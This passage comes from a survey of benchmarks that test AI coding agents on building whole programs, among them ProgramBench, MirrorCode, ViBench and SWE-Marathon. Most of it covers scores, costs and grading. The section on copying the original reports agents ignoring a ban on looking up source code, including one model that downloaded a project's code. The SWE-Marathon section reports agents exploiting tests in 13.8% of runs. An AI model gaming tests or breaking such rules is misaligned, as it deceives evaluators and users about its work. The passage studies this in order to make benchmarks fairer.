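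The number of tests per endpoint also varies. The user management system has 69 tests for eight endpoints, while the course scheduling system has 19 tests for 45 endpoints, so many of its features may get little scrutiny. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tests for 24 of the 30 services. Three other models scored them, and a human researcher decided when their scores differed widely. NL2Repo-Bench has a stronger safeguard, because its tests come from the original projects and the original code passes every one.

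Peng and colleagues classified 277 failures and attributed 50.2% to inconsistencies between files, 26.0% to poor architecture and 23.8% to dependencies. Inconsistencies between files accounted for 62.6% of the Python failures, while dependencies were the largest cause in Java, at 44.7%. Agents often used outdated framework commands or omitted the script that starts the service.

The models date from 2025, and the rise in NL2Repo-Bench scores suggests that current agents would do much better on RepoGenesis too.

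### How much structure to provide

The benchmarks differ mainly in how much they tell the agent:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it still has to decide | How a test finds the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Project structure and function signatures | How each function works | Names in the existing files |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Document with the file layout and all signatures | How each function works and how to package the library | Names in the document |
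| RepoGenesis | Endpoints and data formats | Files, functions and much of the storage | Web requests |
| RepoCraft | High-level description | Features, files, functions and names | Someone or something must match it to the code |
| L2MAC | Feature checklist | Files, functions, names and requests | GPT-4 ports the test |

The agent does more of the design further down the table, and the test results become harder to interpret. A failure in Commit0 almost certainly means that the code is wrong, while a failure in RepoCraft or L2MAC may also mean that the test is calling the wrong part of the code. Failures in RealBench, which supplies class diagrams, are about as hard to interpret as those in NL2Repo-Bench.

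Which details a specification includes also matters, not just how many. RepoGenesis fixes the program's external interface, which gives its tests exact names to use and leaves the internal architecture open. This is clearly the better compromise for a web service. A library's external interface is less distinct because other programs call its functions directly, but a specification can still name the public functions without prescribing the private ones or how to arrange them into files.

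Fixing the outer interface still reveals some of the design to the agent. When a RepoGenesis description lists all the endpoints of a chat service, somebody has already decided what a message contains and how a user joins a group. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real requirements are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that their benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can resolve these problems.

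A benchmark could measure the value of the architecture directly by giving agents two versions of each specification. Both would have the same hidden tests and list the same public functions or web requests, but only one would include the internal file layout and private functions. DesBench compared different levels of detail, but its more detailed versions also supplied names that the tests relied on. With the public names in both versions, an agent could not fail by guessing them wrong, so a lower score without the layout would mean that it had trouble designing the program. A higher score without the layout would mean that it had found a structure that suited it better than the original.

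## Rebuilding a complete program from its observable behaviour

A finished command-line program has a fixed outer interface. A user types a command with options, and the program prints text or writes a file. A benchmark can therefore let a coding agent run an existing program without seeing its source code, and ask it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The grading software runs the same commands on both programs and compares the results. Because these tests call no functions by name, the agent can choose its own files, functions and data structures.

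The agent can also run the original program to fill gaps in the documentation. Suppose the program sorts the lines of a file, and the manual mentions an option to ignore case without specifying whether "Apple" or "apple" comes first. The agent can find out by running the program on a file that contains both words, though it learns only about the cases it thinks to try. Software testers call such a source of right answers an oracle.

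### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 200 open-source programs. The smallest has 212 lines of code and the median has 8,635. The hardest include the video converter FFmpeg, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. *SpecFirst* (2026), which has agents work out a specification before they write code, lists 28 of the tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

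The agent gets the program, its user documentation, and any test files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. It has no internet access and must finish within six hours and 1,000 steps. It can write in any programming language. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every hidden test.

A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. Unlike the agents taking the benchmark, it could read the source code. It tried inputs on the original program, recorded the outputs, and used line coverage to find code that no test had run yet. Software then removed any test that the original failed or passed only sometimes, and any that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

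In a sample of 100 projects, these tests covered 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was lower for some of the largest programs, including FFmpeg at 46.7%. An agent could therefore pass every FFmpeg test without reproducing the behaviour of more than half the code.

Requiring every test to pass is a strict standard. If a program had 770 independent behaviours and the agent got each one right 99% of the time, about one attempt in 2,300 would succeed. For half of all attempts to succeed, the agent would have to get each behaviour right 99.91% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the true odds are better, but a very good copy can still easily fail.

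None of the nine models in the first round resolved a task. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Passed every test | Passed at least 95% of tests | Average model calls per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
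| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

The paper, dated May 6, reported no solved tasks, but by May 12 one of its two lead authors had announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one. *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that the model solved it on two reasoning settings, writing the program in C on one and in Python on the other. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reports that, on the higher setting, the model resolved 1 of the 200 programs (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 (13.5%). These results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

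The time and step limits had little to do with the low scores. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in one step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. As with GPT-5 on NL2Repo-Bench, GPT 5.4's score partly reflects how soon it stopped working.

The hardest tasks may also be unfair, because the agent that wrote the tests knew far more about each program than the agent rebuilding it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues reply that the builder can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no tests that used options missing from the documentation. That is a good defence for a small utility, but FFmpeg supports so many formats and combinations of options that nobody could try more than a small fraction of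 them in six hours, so failing to rebuild it is weak evidence that an agent programs badly.

*ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks in the same format from Vetto, a company that audited the released benchmark and found recurring faults. One fault is duplicate tests. These hardly matter when the agent must pass every test, but they give some features too much weight in the test pass rate and in the count of programs that pass more than 95% of their tests.

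The other faults are problems with the working environment, unfair tests, and ways to score points without doing the task. To avoid them, Vetto generates tests for each program in up to 15 independent runs across five models, then merges the tests that check the same thing. Other agents inspect the tasks, repair them, and try to exploit them. When repairs keep failing, a person decides whether to fix or reject the task. These steps are meant to make the score fairer rather than the test harder, so results on the two sets need not match.

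### What the rebuilt programs look like inside

Since the grading ignores internal structure, Yang, Lieret and colleagues examined it separately. They compared the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests with the original programs. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, while the originals had 3,068. The agents' programs also had 3 files instead of 15, and far fewer functions, which were usually longer.

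These programs are probably shorter partly because they lack some of the originals' behaviour, since they could fail up to a quarter of their tests. The originals may also contain code for features that the tests do not cover. The tendency to use a few large files is clearer, but the test results cannot show whether it does any harm, because a program in one file can produce exactly the same output as a program in fifteen.

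### MirrorCode

The research group Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR and released it in June 2026. It has only 25 programs but lets agents work far longer on each. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, cryptography tools and software for biologists. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original and read its documentation, but cannot see the source code or use the internet.

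The main design difference is that the agent also gets some of the tests and a tool that scores its program on them, which it can run any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so a program that only looks up the answers to the visible tests will fail. A task counts as solved only if the program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible or hidden.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, an evolutionary-tree toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The job took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, whereas METR's time horizons mostly use measured human times rather than estimates.

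The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule the task is unsolved, although few users would notice the fault.

The share of programs counted as solved depends on the pass threshold. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as reporting at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs, or 68%. Four more had a run that passed over 99% of tests, and counting them would raise the share to 84%. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

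In those figures, a program counts as solved if any run solves it. Average solve rates are lower. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* lists 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The reports disagree about whether any model solved one of the largest programs. The Decoder says none did, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both can be true if the copy of pkl fell just short of 100%, since the paper also calls the gotree rebuilds successful.

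The size of the original can also overstate how much an agent has to rebuild. One target, qsv_select, has 87,000 lines by the paper's count, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Most of that code presumably serves other purposes, so an agent would not have to reproduce it.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected more generally that the programs are mostly collections of simple, separate functions with little architecture. If so, a 16,000-line toolkit would be closer to 40 short tasks than to one long one, and much easier than its length suggests. The objection is somewhat convincing for gotree, because a mistake in one command need not affect the next. It is less convincing for an interpreter such as pkl, where the part that reads the code and the part that runs it must treat every feature of the language consistently.

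### How much the budget matters

GPT-5.5 took both benchmarks in mid-2026. It fully solved 0.5% of ProgramBench and 44% of MirrorCode. These are the main differences in the rules:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode, original study | MirrorCode, current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | 15, medium and large only |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds | About two-thirds |
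| Programming language | Agent's choice | Set by the task, from six | Set by the task, usually Go and Ada |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs; no time limit | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |

Epoch AI considers a large budget essential for a serious attempt, and notes that many benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. If spending had been steady, a $10 limit would have stopped the $251 gotree run after about half an hour. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days without human involvement.

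Spending more money doesn't guarantee a better program, though. On ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7 but completed fewer programs to the 95% level. Almost every agent stopped before reaching a limit, so raising the limits would have changed little without something to keep the agents working.

In MirrorCode, the visible tests can show an agent that its program isn't finished. An agent that has passed 1,700 of 1,800 tests has 100 specific failures to investigate. In terms of the theory of long builds, the tests raise the share of errors that the agent repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose by 19 points when it could see the tests, with no other help. Visible tests probably also account for some of the gap between ProgramBench and MirrorCode, and some comes from the choice of programs.

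A controlled comparison would run the same model on the same programs, with and without visible tests, at several budgets. It could also include a version in which the harness makes the agent keep working whenever it tries to submit early, so that the difference between short and long attempts reflects only the budget.

Apart from its budget, the current leaderboard also differs from the original study in its programs and languages. Epoch AI has dropped the small programs and now tests each remaining program in two of the study's six languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has relatively little public code. Each model makes three attempts at every program in each language, for a total of 90. The seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run. Scores on this leaderboard are therefore not comparable with the 56% in the original study, and a lower score for a newer model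 would not mean that the model is worse. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

### Copying and remembering the original

Every program in ProgramBench is open source, so an agent with an internet connection could download the code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried giving agents internet access while forbidding them to look up the source. Nine model judges then read the record of each run. A majority found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but only 1% of GPT 5 mini's.

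The judges often disagreed. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program might have used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. For the three models that cheated most, the judges were divided on 40% to 57% of tasks. Yang, Lieret and colleagues concluded that it was better to block the internet entirely.

Both benchmarks also stop an agent from submitting the original program inside a thin wrapper. ProgramBench deletes copies of the original before grading, and MirrorCode grades the new code on a separate system that doesn't contain it. To test these defences, Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

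Such barriers cannot remove what a model learned in training, which may include parts of the source code or knowledge of how the program works from manuals, tutorials and discussions. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested for recall of source code by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest.

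This result is hard to interpret. Opus's score may have fallen because it had been relying on remembered code, or because it writes better programs in the original languages. The GPT models' scores rose, which suggests that their usual choice of language was not the best one for them. A model can also translate an algorithm it remembers into another language, so even an unchanged score wouldn't rule out memory.

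Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI infers from this that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it cannot rule out that memorisation helped. It expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to unfamiliar software.

The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. If agents can rebuild programs they don't seem to remember, memory of the code isn't necessary. The failures show only that memory isn't sufficient, and the two groups of programs may also differ in difficulty. Famous programs are more likely to appear often in training data, and many are large and complicated, so an agent could fail on one even if memory helped it considerably.

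A screen can also miss a model that has learned a program's design or the quirks of its file format but cannot repeat its source code. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, which prevents developers from training on those tasks, but if the programs are open source, their code may already be in the training data. Stronger evidence would come from targets of similar difficulty, either programs written after a model's training ended or company software that was never public.

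Vetto argues the opposite, that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot state it in the other. The comparison is an analogy rather than measured evidence, and it applies less well when the program's help text reveals its name. In an early ProgramBench trial, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a project this way and downloaded its code.

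### Requirements without a program to run

RAL-Bench also starts from existing software, but the model cannot run it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, chose 38 Python projects and wrote a short description of each from its documentation, public functions and source code. They removed implementation details and the file layout from the descriptions, then supplied the names of the modules the tests would use.

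As in DesBench, mismatched names can cause many failures. On Stegano, a tool for hiding messages in images, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests without the module names and 67% with them.

None of the 16 models scored above 45% on the functional tests. Each model wrote the entire project in one pass, with no chance to run it and fix errors, so this figure doesn't measure how well coding agents perform. Each project also has only 10 to 19 functional tests, even when the original is as large as Pygments, a syntax highlighter with 109,500 lines of code.

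RAL-Bench is more unusual in measuring qualities that a comparison of outputs ignores. A rebuilt program could give all the right answers and take a thousand times as long, and neither ProgramBench nor MirrorCode would deduct anything unless the program ran out of time. Pan and colleagues combine five measures into one score:

score = 0.36 M + 0.24 S + 0.16 R + 0.12 E + 0.12 U

M is maintainability, based on an index of how simple the code is. S is security, based on the number of high-risk problems that a code checker finds. R is robustness, the share of tests with invalid or unusual input that the program passes. E is speed, and U is the use of memory and processor time. Every measure except robustness compares the new program with the original.

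The formula has some odd consequences. If g is the new program's maintainability index and b is the original's, then

M = (g/b) / (1 + g/b).

An exact copy has g equal to b, so M is 0.5 and the total score is at most 0.82. A short program that did nothing would have no security problems, so S would be 1. If its code were at least as simple as the original's, it would score at least 0.42, about half the exact copy's maximum, while failing every test of robustness, speed and resource use. The non-functional score is therefore meaningful only alongside the functional score, which Pan and colleagues report separately.

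### A C compiler written by 16 agents

The first ProgramBench results came from agents working alone. By October 2026, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) was using the benchmark's tasks to study teams. In a much larger team trial in early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run.

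Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as FFmpeg, SQLite and Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

An existing program, the long-established C compiler GCC, again served as the oracle. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide up. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler handle the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the new compiler's files, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could then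 work on a different bug.

The compiler has several known defects:

- It cannot produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and calls GCC for that stage instead.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It fails to compile some projects.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

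Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini could not get the model to fix several of the remaining limitations. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner, in an outside review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, called the result "a competent textbook implementation", something a strong team of undergraduates might produce.

The 99% figure is less independent than a score on hidden tests, because the agents used the test results to find their mistakes. Although no person wrote the compiler's code, Carlini specified part of its design in advance and kept improving the tests and the harness as he saw what went wrong. The result also comes from a single project, on a subject with many textbooks and open-source examples. The agents couldn't look these up because they worked without the internet, but they may have learned about them in training.

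Still, a program that compiles Linux has to get a very large number of connected details right. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real projects. This progress happened within one generation of models.

### What the original program has already decided

An agent rebuilding gotree can run the original program to see which commands it needs, what they are called, and how to report an invalid file. Biologists and programmers settled these design questions over years of use, so the agent doesn't have to. A system-design prompt for a chat service comes with no program to run. If the checklist doesn't cover what happens to unread messages when someone leaves a group, the agent has to choose a sensible rule or ask.

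Rebuilding also tests whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar program works, which a system-design prompt doesn't test. The agent has to guess a rule, design an input that would show whether the guess is wrong, and revise its program. The four models that Yang, Lieret and colleagues studied most closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions investigating the original program. Clark considers the ability to learn how a program works more important than the improvement in coding.

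Exact comparison also rewards fidelity over quality. If the original has a bug or a confusing error message that the tests cover, the agent has to reproduce it, and an improvement counts as a failure. A programmer replacing an old payroll system may need this precision because other software may depend on the system's quirks, but exact reproduction would be a strange goal for a new product.

These benchmarks could not include many services. A link shortener that generates random codes would fail an exact comparison with itself, because each run would produce different links. ProgramBench removes tests that the original program doesn't pass consistently, which excludes random behaviour unless a test can ignore the random part. Command-line programs also usually serve one user at a time and then exit, whereas a chat service has to keep several people's messages in order, preserve them through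 a restart, and handle a connection that drops while someone is sending one.

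## Trying out the finished product, and adding requirements over time

Several benchmarks now have an AI agent test the finished program as a customer would, by using it in a browser. The designers write test plans in plain language. For a link shortener, a plan might be "sign up, shorten an address, open the short link, and check that the number of clicks has risen to one". A browser agent, a model that can look at a web page, click and type, follows each plan on the running program and reports whether the expected result appeared.

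The plans name no files or functions, so a program with any architecture can pass. A link shortener that generates random codes can also pass, since the agent only needs the link to work. This method comes closest, of all the automatic ones, to an executable test of an interview-style prompt. It would have failed the Code-L2MAC link shortener, because visitors cannot shorten an address with it.

### ViBench 2.0

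*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build web products by describing them to a coding agent. The benchmark has 17 products modelled on widely used software. For each one, the agent receives a series of feature requests, about 14 per product and 241 in total, and keeps extending the same program. After the last request, a browser agent runs the product's test plans, which average 32 per product and total 544. A build succeeds only if it passes every plan.

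Replit tested nine models. The three strongest passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. None of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, delivered a fully working product.

Under the p^n model, if each of 32 plans had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of builds would pass them all. The higher figure of 65% suggests that failures cluster. For example, a broken login page could cause several plans to fail in one build without affecting other builds.

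The evidence for clustering is weak, though. A true pass rate of 98.4% would round to 98% and give 60%. The products may also have different numbers of plans. If half had 10 plans and half had 54, a 98% chance of passing each plan would give 58% without any clustering.

Most of the unsuccessful products must have been nearly complete. At 98%, a build fails 0.64 plans on average. If the same model had the 65% success rate, the other 35% of builds account for all of those failures, averaging slightly under two each. How much this matters to a customer depends on which plans failed.

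Replit has published eight of the products and keeps the other nine private. On those eight, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Those percentages would match 1 and then 17 successes in 32 builds, with four attempts at each product. With so few builds, the 53% could easily be off by 15 points, but chance cannot explain a 50-point rise.

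Replit uses ViBench to choose the models for its platform. Vaezipoor writes in *Vibe Check* that the company runs the benchmark about ten times a week to check performance and cost before changes reach customers. Vaezipoor works for Georgian, a Replit investor that helped create the first ViBench. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), Replit combines the benchmark results with A/B tests, which compare two versions of its agent on real users. Replit has a good reason to make the benchmark accurate, because it would lose customers by picking a bad model. But the tasks reflect Replit's business, so another company might find a different model best.

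### How accurate the browser agent has to be

When one failed plan fails the whole build, the grader's mistakes also add up. Suppose each of 32 plans has five steps, and the browser agent wrongly fails 1% of steps. A perfect product would then pass all 160 steps only about 20% of the time.

Catasta reports that Replit validated its grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable, but the published agreement figure comes from the first version of the benchmark. In *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), the browser agent and human experts gave the same verdict on 99% of 1,082 test steps. An agreement rate of 99% would be too low for version 2.0 if every disagreement were a false failure and the errors were independent.

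The version 2.0 results limit how often the grader could have wrongly failed a plan. Again assuming independent errors, a rate above about 1.3% would have kept the success rate below 65% even if all of the best model's builds had been perfect. The results don't set a similar limit on false passes, which would make the models look better than they are.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, uses a second model to reduce false failures on its own benchmark. The second model reviews the screenshots, page contents and actions behind every failed check, and the failure counts only if that evidence supports it. Passed checks aren't reviewed, so this correction can only raise scores.

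### Vibe Code Bench and WebGen-Bench

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests whether models can build complete web applications from descriptions of less than a page, written without technical terms. One application, "Zeeter", is a microblog with followers, likes, comments and search, much like the one in the L2MAC benchmark. Unlike L2MAC, Vibe Code Bench provides a real database and test versions of payment and email services. The model chooses its own programming tools and can work for up to five hours or 1,000 turns.

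Software engineers checked that each test passes when the feature works and fails when it doesn't. The score is the average share of tests passed per application, so it resembles ViBench's 98% more than its 65%. These are some of the results as of December 3, 2026, all in the OpenHands harness:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
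| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 | 1 hour 1 minute |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, version 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | $33.88 | 1 hour 28 minutes |

The cheapest of these models scored nine points below the leader and cost about a fortieth as much. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. It also found that models often submitted their work with many turns left, the same problem that lowered GPT-5's score on NL2Repo-Bench. Weaker models sometimes kept editing until time ran out and left an application that didn't work.

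These scores are not comparable with those from before November 23, 2026. Until then, an application passed a test if 90% of the steps succeeded, and now every step must succeed. *Vibe Code Bench*, the benchmark's conference summary, reports 10,131 steps in 964 tests, or about 10.5 per test, so an application could usually fail one step and still pass under the old rule. When Vals AI regraded the applications it already had under the new rule, all the scores fell.

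WebGen-Bench, an earlier benchmark, has 101 website descriptions. Each of its tests pairs an action in the browser with an expected result, and a browser agent marks it yes, partial or no. *VISTA* (2026) notes that WebGen-Bench also assesses the site's appearance, which a functional test would ignore. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoWeb* that WebGen-Bench's grader agreed with people 86–94% of the time, which makes it better suited to an average score than to a strict one.

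WebGen-Bench's standard method has the model pick a starter template and generate the website from it. When Nukrai and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same website descriptions in a harness that let it run and revise its code, its functional score rose substantially. Results from the standard method therefore understate what the same models can do as agents.

### What one user in a browser can miss

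A browser agent can check only what appears on the screen, and it usually acts like a single well-behaved customer. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) graded the same products in two ways to find out what this misses. Eight models each made three attempts to build 12 business applications modeled on products such as Shopify and Calendly. A set of hidden tests sent requests directly to the program in formats set by the specification, and a browser agent tried out the interface.

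The two methods sometimes gave very different results. GPT-5.5's clone of HubSpot, a tool for keeping customer and sales records, passed about 85% of the direct tests but only about 14% of the browser checks. The program could calculate and store the right data, but users had no way to reach many of its features. With GPT-5.6 Sol, some actions seemed to succeed on screen, but the direct tests showed that the program had stored the wrong data or changed nothing.

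Many faults appear only when two people act at once or someone sends invalid data. These are some of the most common, each out of 24 builds by all eight models:

| Product imitated | Fault | Builds affected |
|---|---|---|
| Notion | Accepts a malformed date or an invalid option | 23 |
| Shopify | Two customers can both buy the last item | 22 |
| Calendly | Offers appointments in an hour that the spring clock change skips | 18 |
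| Figma | One account can open another's private workspace | 18 |
| Calendly | Two people can book the same slot | 16 |

Nearly all of the faulty shops would pass a test plan in which one customer buys one item. The designers could write a plan with two customers buying at once, but clicks in two browsers may not arrive close enough together to trigger the fault. Direct requests work better because software can send them almost simultaneously.

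The models in this experiment date from mid-2026 or earlier, and the counts include results from weak models. The designers also built a particularly difficult requirement into each product, so the table is more useful for knowing which faults to look for than for estimating how common they are in ordinary applications.

The Figma fault is also a security failure, and insecure code can easily pass functional tests. If a password-reset page lets anyone reset any account's password, a test in which a user resets their own will still pass. BaxBench runs both functional tests and attacks on the web backends that models generate, meaning the parts of a service that run on a server and handle its data. A backend fails if an attack succeeds, even if it passes every functional test.

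*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) applies the same idea to new features in existing projects. It uses features whose original code had a security flaw that somebody later fixed. The task description doesn't mention the risk, because customers who describe an application in plain language rarely know about such flaws. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that it blocks the attack that the flaw allowed.

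*SWE-WebDevBench* tested six commercial platforms that build applications from descriptions. None scored above 65% on security, against a target of 90%, and polished interfaces often hid missing or broken backends. The study covers only 18 combinations of platform and subject area, and it calls for a larger replication.

### Gaming the tests in long tasks

An agent that works for hours has time to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark has 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In five, the agent has to build an imitation of a whole product. One is a Slack-like chat service that has to pass 129 tests of its web requests, 11 of its link to an older chat system and three of its behaviour after a crash. A browser agent then tries the interface, and the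 final score is the lower of the test result and the browser agent's result.

The team ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30% of tasks. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so later ones might well do better.

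In 13.8% of runs, or about 180, agents tried to exploit the tests or their environment. Desai and colleagues reviewed the full record of each run with a language model's help and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, such as examining the grading software or opening a file of solutions. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted program contains a deliberate way around the tests. The exploit succeeds only if the program then passes.

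The 13.8% figure is therefore not the share of runs that passed by cheating. It also depends on the model that reviewed the records, and an agent may read a test file just to understand an error. On the other hand, the tasks were unusually well protected against cheating. Before accepting a task, the team had another agent search for ways to cheat and fixed the weaknesses it found. Without this step, more exploits would probably succeed.

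As in MirrorCode, most SWE-Marathon tasks give the coding agent some checks and keep others hidden. The coding agent has less to exploit when the grader is a browser agent with hidden test plans, although a page that displays "saved" without saving anything could still fool the grader. A plan can guard against this by having the grader reload the page or log in again, then look for the saved data.

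### Adding features to an existing build

Customers rarely know everything they want at the start. Someone might use a link shortener for a week and then ask for shared team accounts. The agent has to add this feature to a program it designed without knowing about teams.

Nukrai and colleagues extended 32 of the WebGen-Bench descriptions into series of ten requests each, using features from real websites. After each request, a browser agent runs three tests of the new feature, one test of how it works with an earlier feature, and one test of something the customer requested earlier. All 14 models did worst on the tests that combined features. ClassEval-Pro found the same problem on a smaller scale, with methods within a class.

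The benchmark's main score, called Grade, averages over customers with every level of tolerance, from those who accept anything to those who leave after one failed test. A plain average of the results would assume that customers continue however bad the program gets. Suppose an agent scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 on three requests, for a plain average of 0.83. Customers who accept a score of 0.6 stay for all three requests. Stricter customers leave after the second, so the third counts as zero and their average is 0.53. If customers' minimum acceptable scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Grade is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.71.

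Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade, 0.694, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.684. Fable 5 also wrote the requests that follow each original description, which may have given it an advantage, and the gap is small enough that this could account for its lead.

Agents scored lower on later requests that depended on more of the earlier features. Their own code might have become hard to extend, or such features might be harder to add to any program. Zhong and colleagues separated these explanations in the first ViBench by having models add features both to a clean reference program and to programs they had built themselves. Seven of the nine models did worse on their own programs. The state of the existing program therefore matters, though the cause may be a feature that never worked rather than poor structure.

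A new feature can also break an old one. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests new requirements and existing behaviour separately. On average, agents preserved over 98% of the existing behaviour, but they preserved all of it in only 70% to 88% of runs. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests changes to websites, 10.8% of the reported runs broke something that had worked earlier in the same run.

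The best agent in LongCLI-Bench, using Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed only 16.7% of the 20 tasks. That figure is a poor measure of how agents do on programming tasks in general, because Feng and colleagues started with about 1,000 university assignments and work projects and removed the many that OpenAI's Codex could already do. Giving agents a human plan or guidance during the work helped more than letting them correct themselves from test results.

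### Verbosity and structural erosion

A browser agent cannot see whether a program is becoming harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. For each problem, an agent writes a program for the first stage and extends it at each later one. The specification fixes only the program's commands or web requests, and the agent cannot see the tests.

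In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. In the first stage, the tool only has to search Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program can pass the first stage easily, but it will have to rewrite much of its code for the second and again for the fifth.

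Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through a function, which grows with every "if" or loop. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a link shortener has one 64-line function with a complexity of 12 and two 16-line functions with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 96, 16 and 16, so erosion is 96/128, or 0.75. Because of the threshold, a small change to one function can change erosion a lot in a small program. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero.

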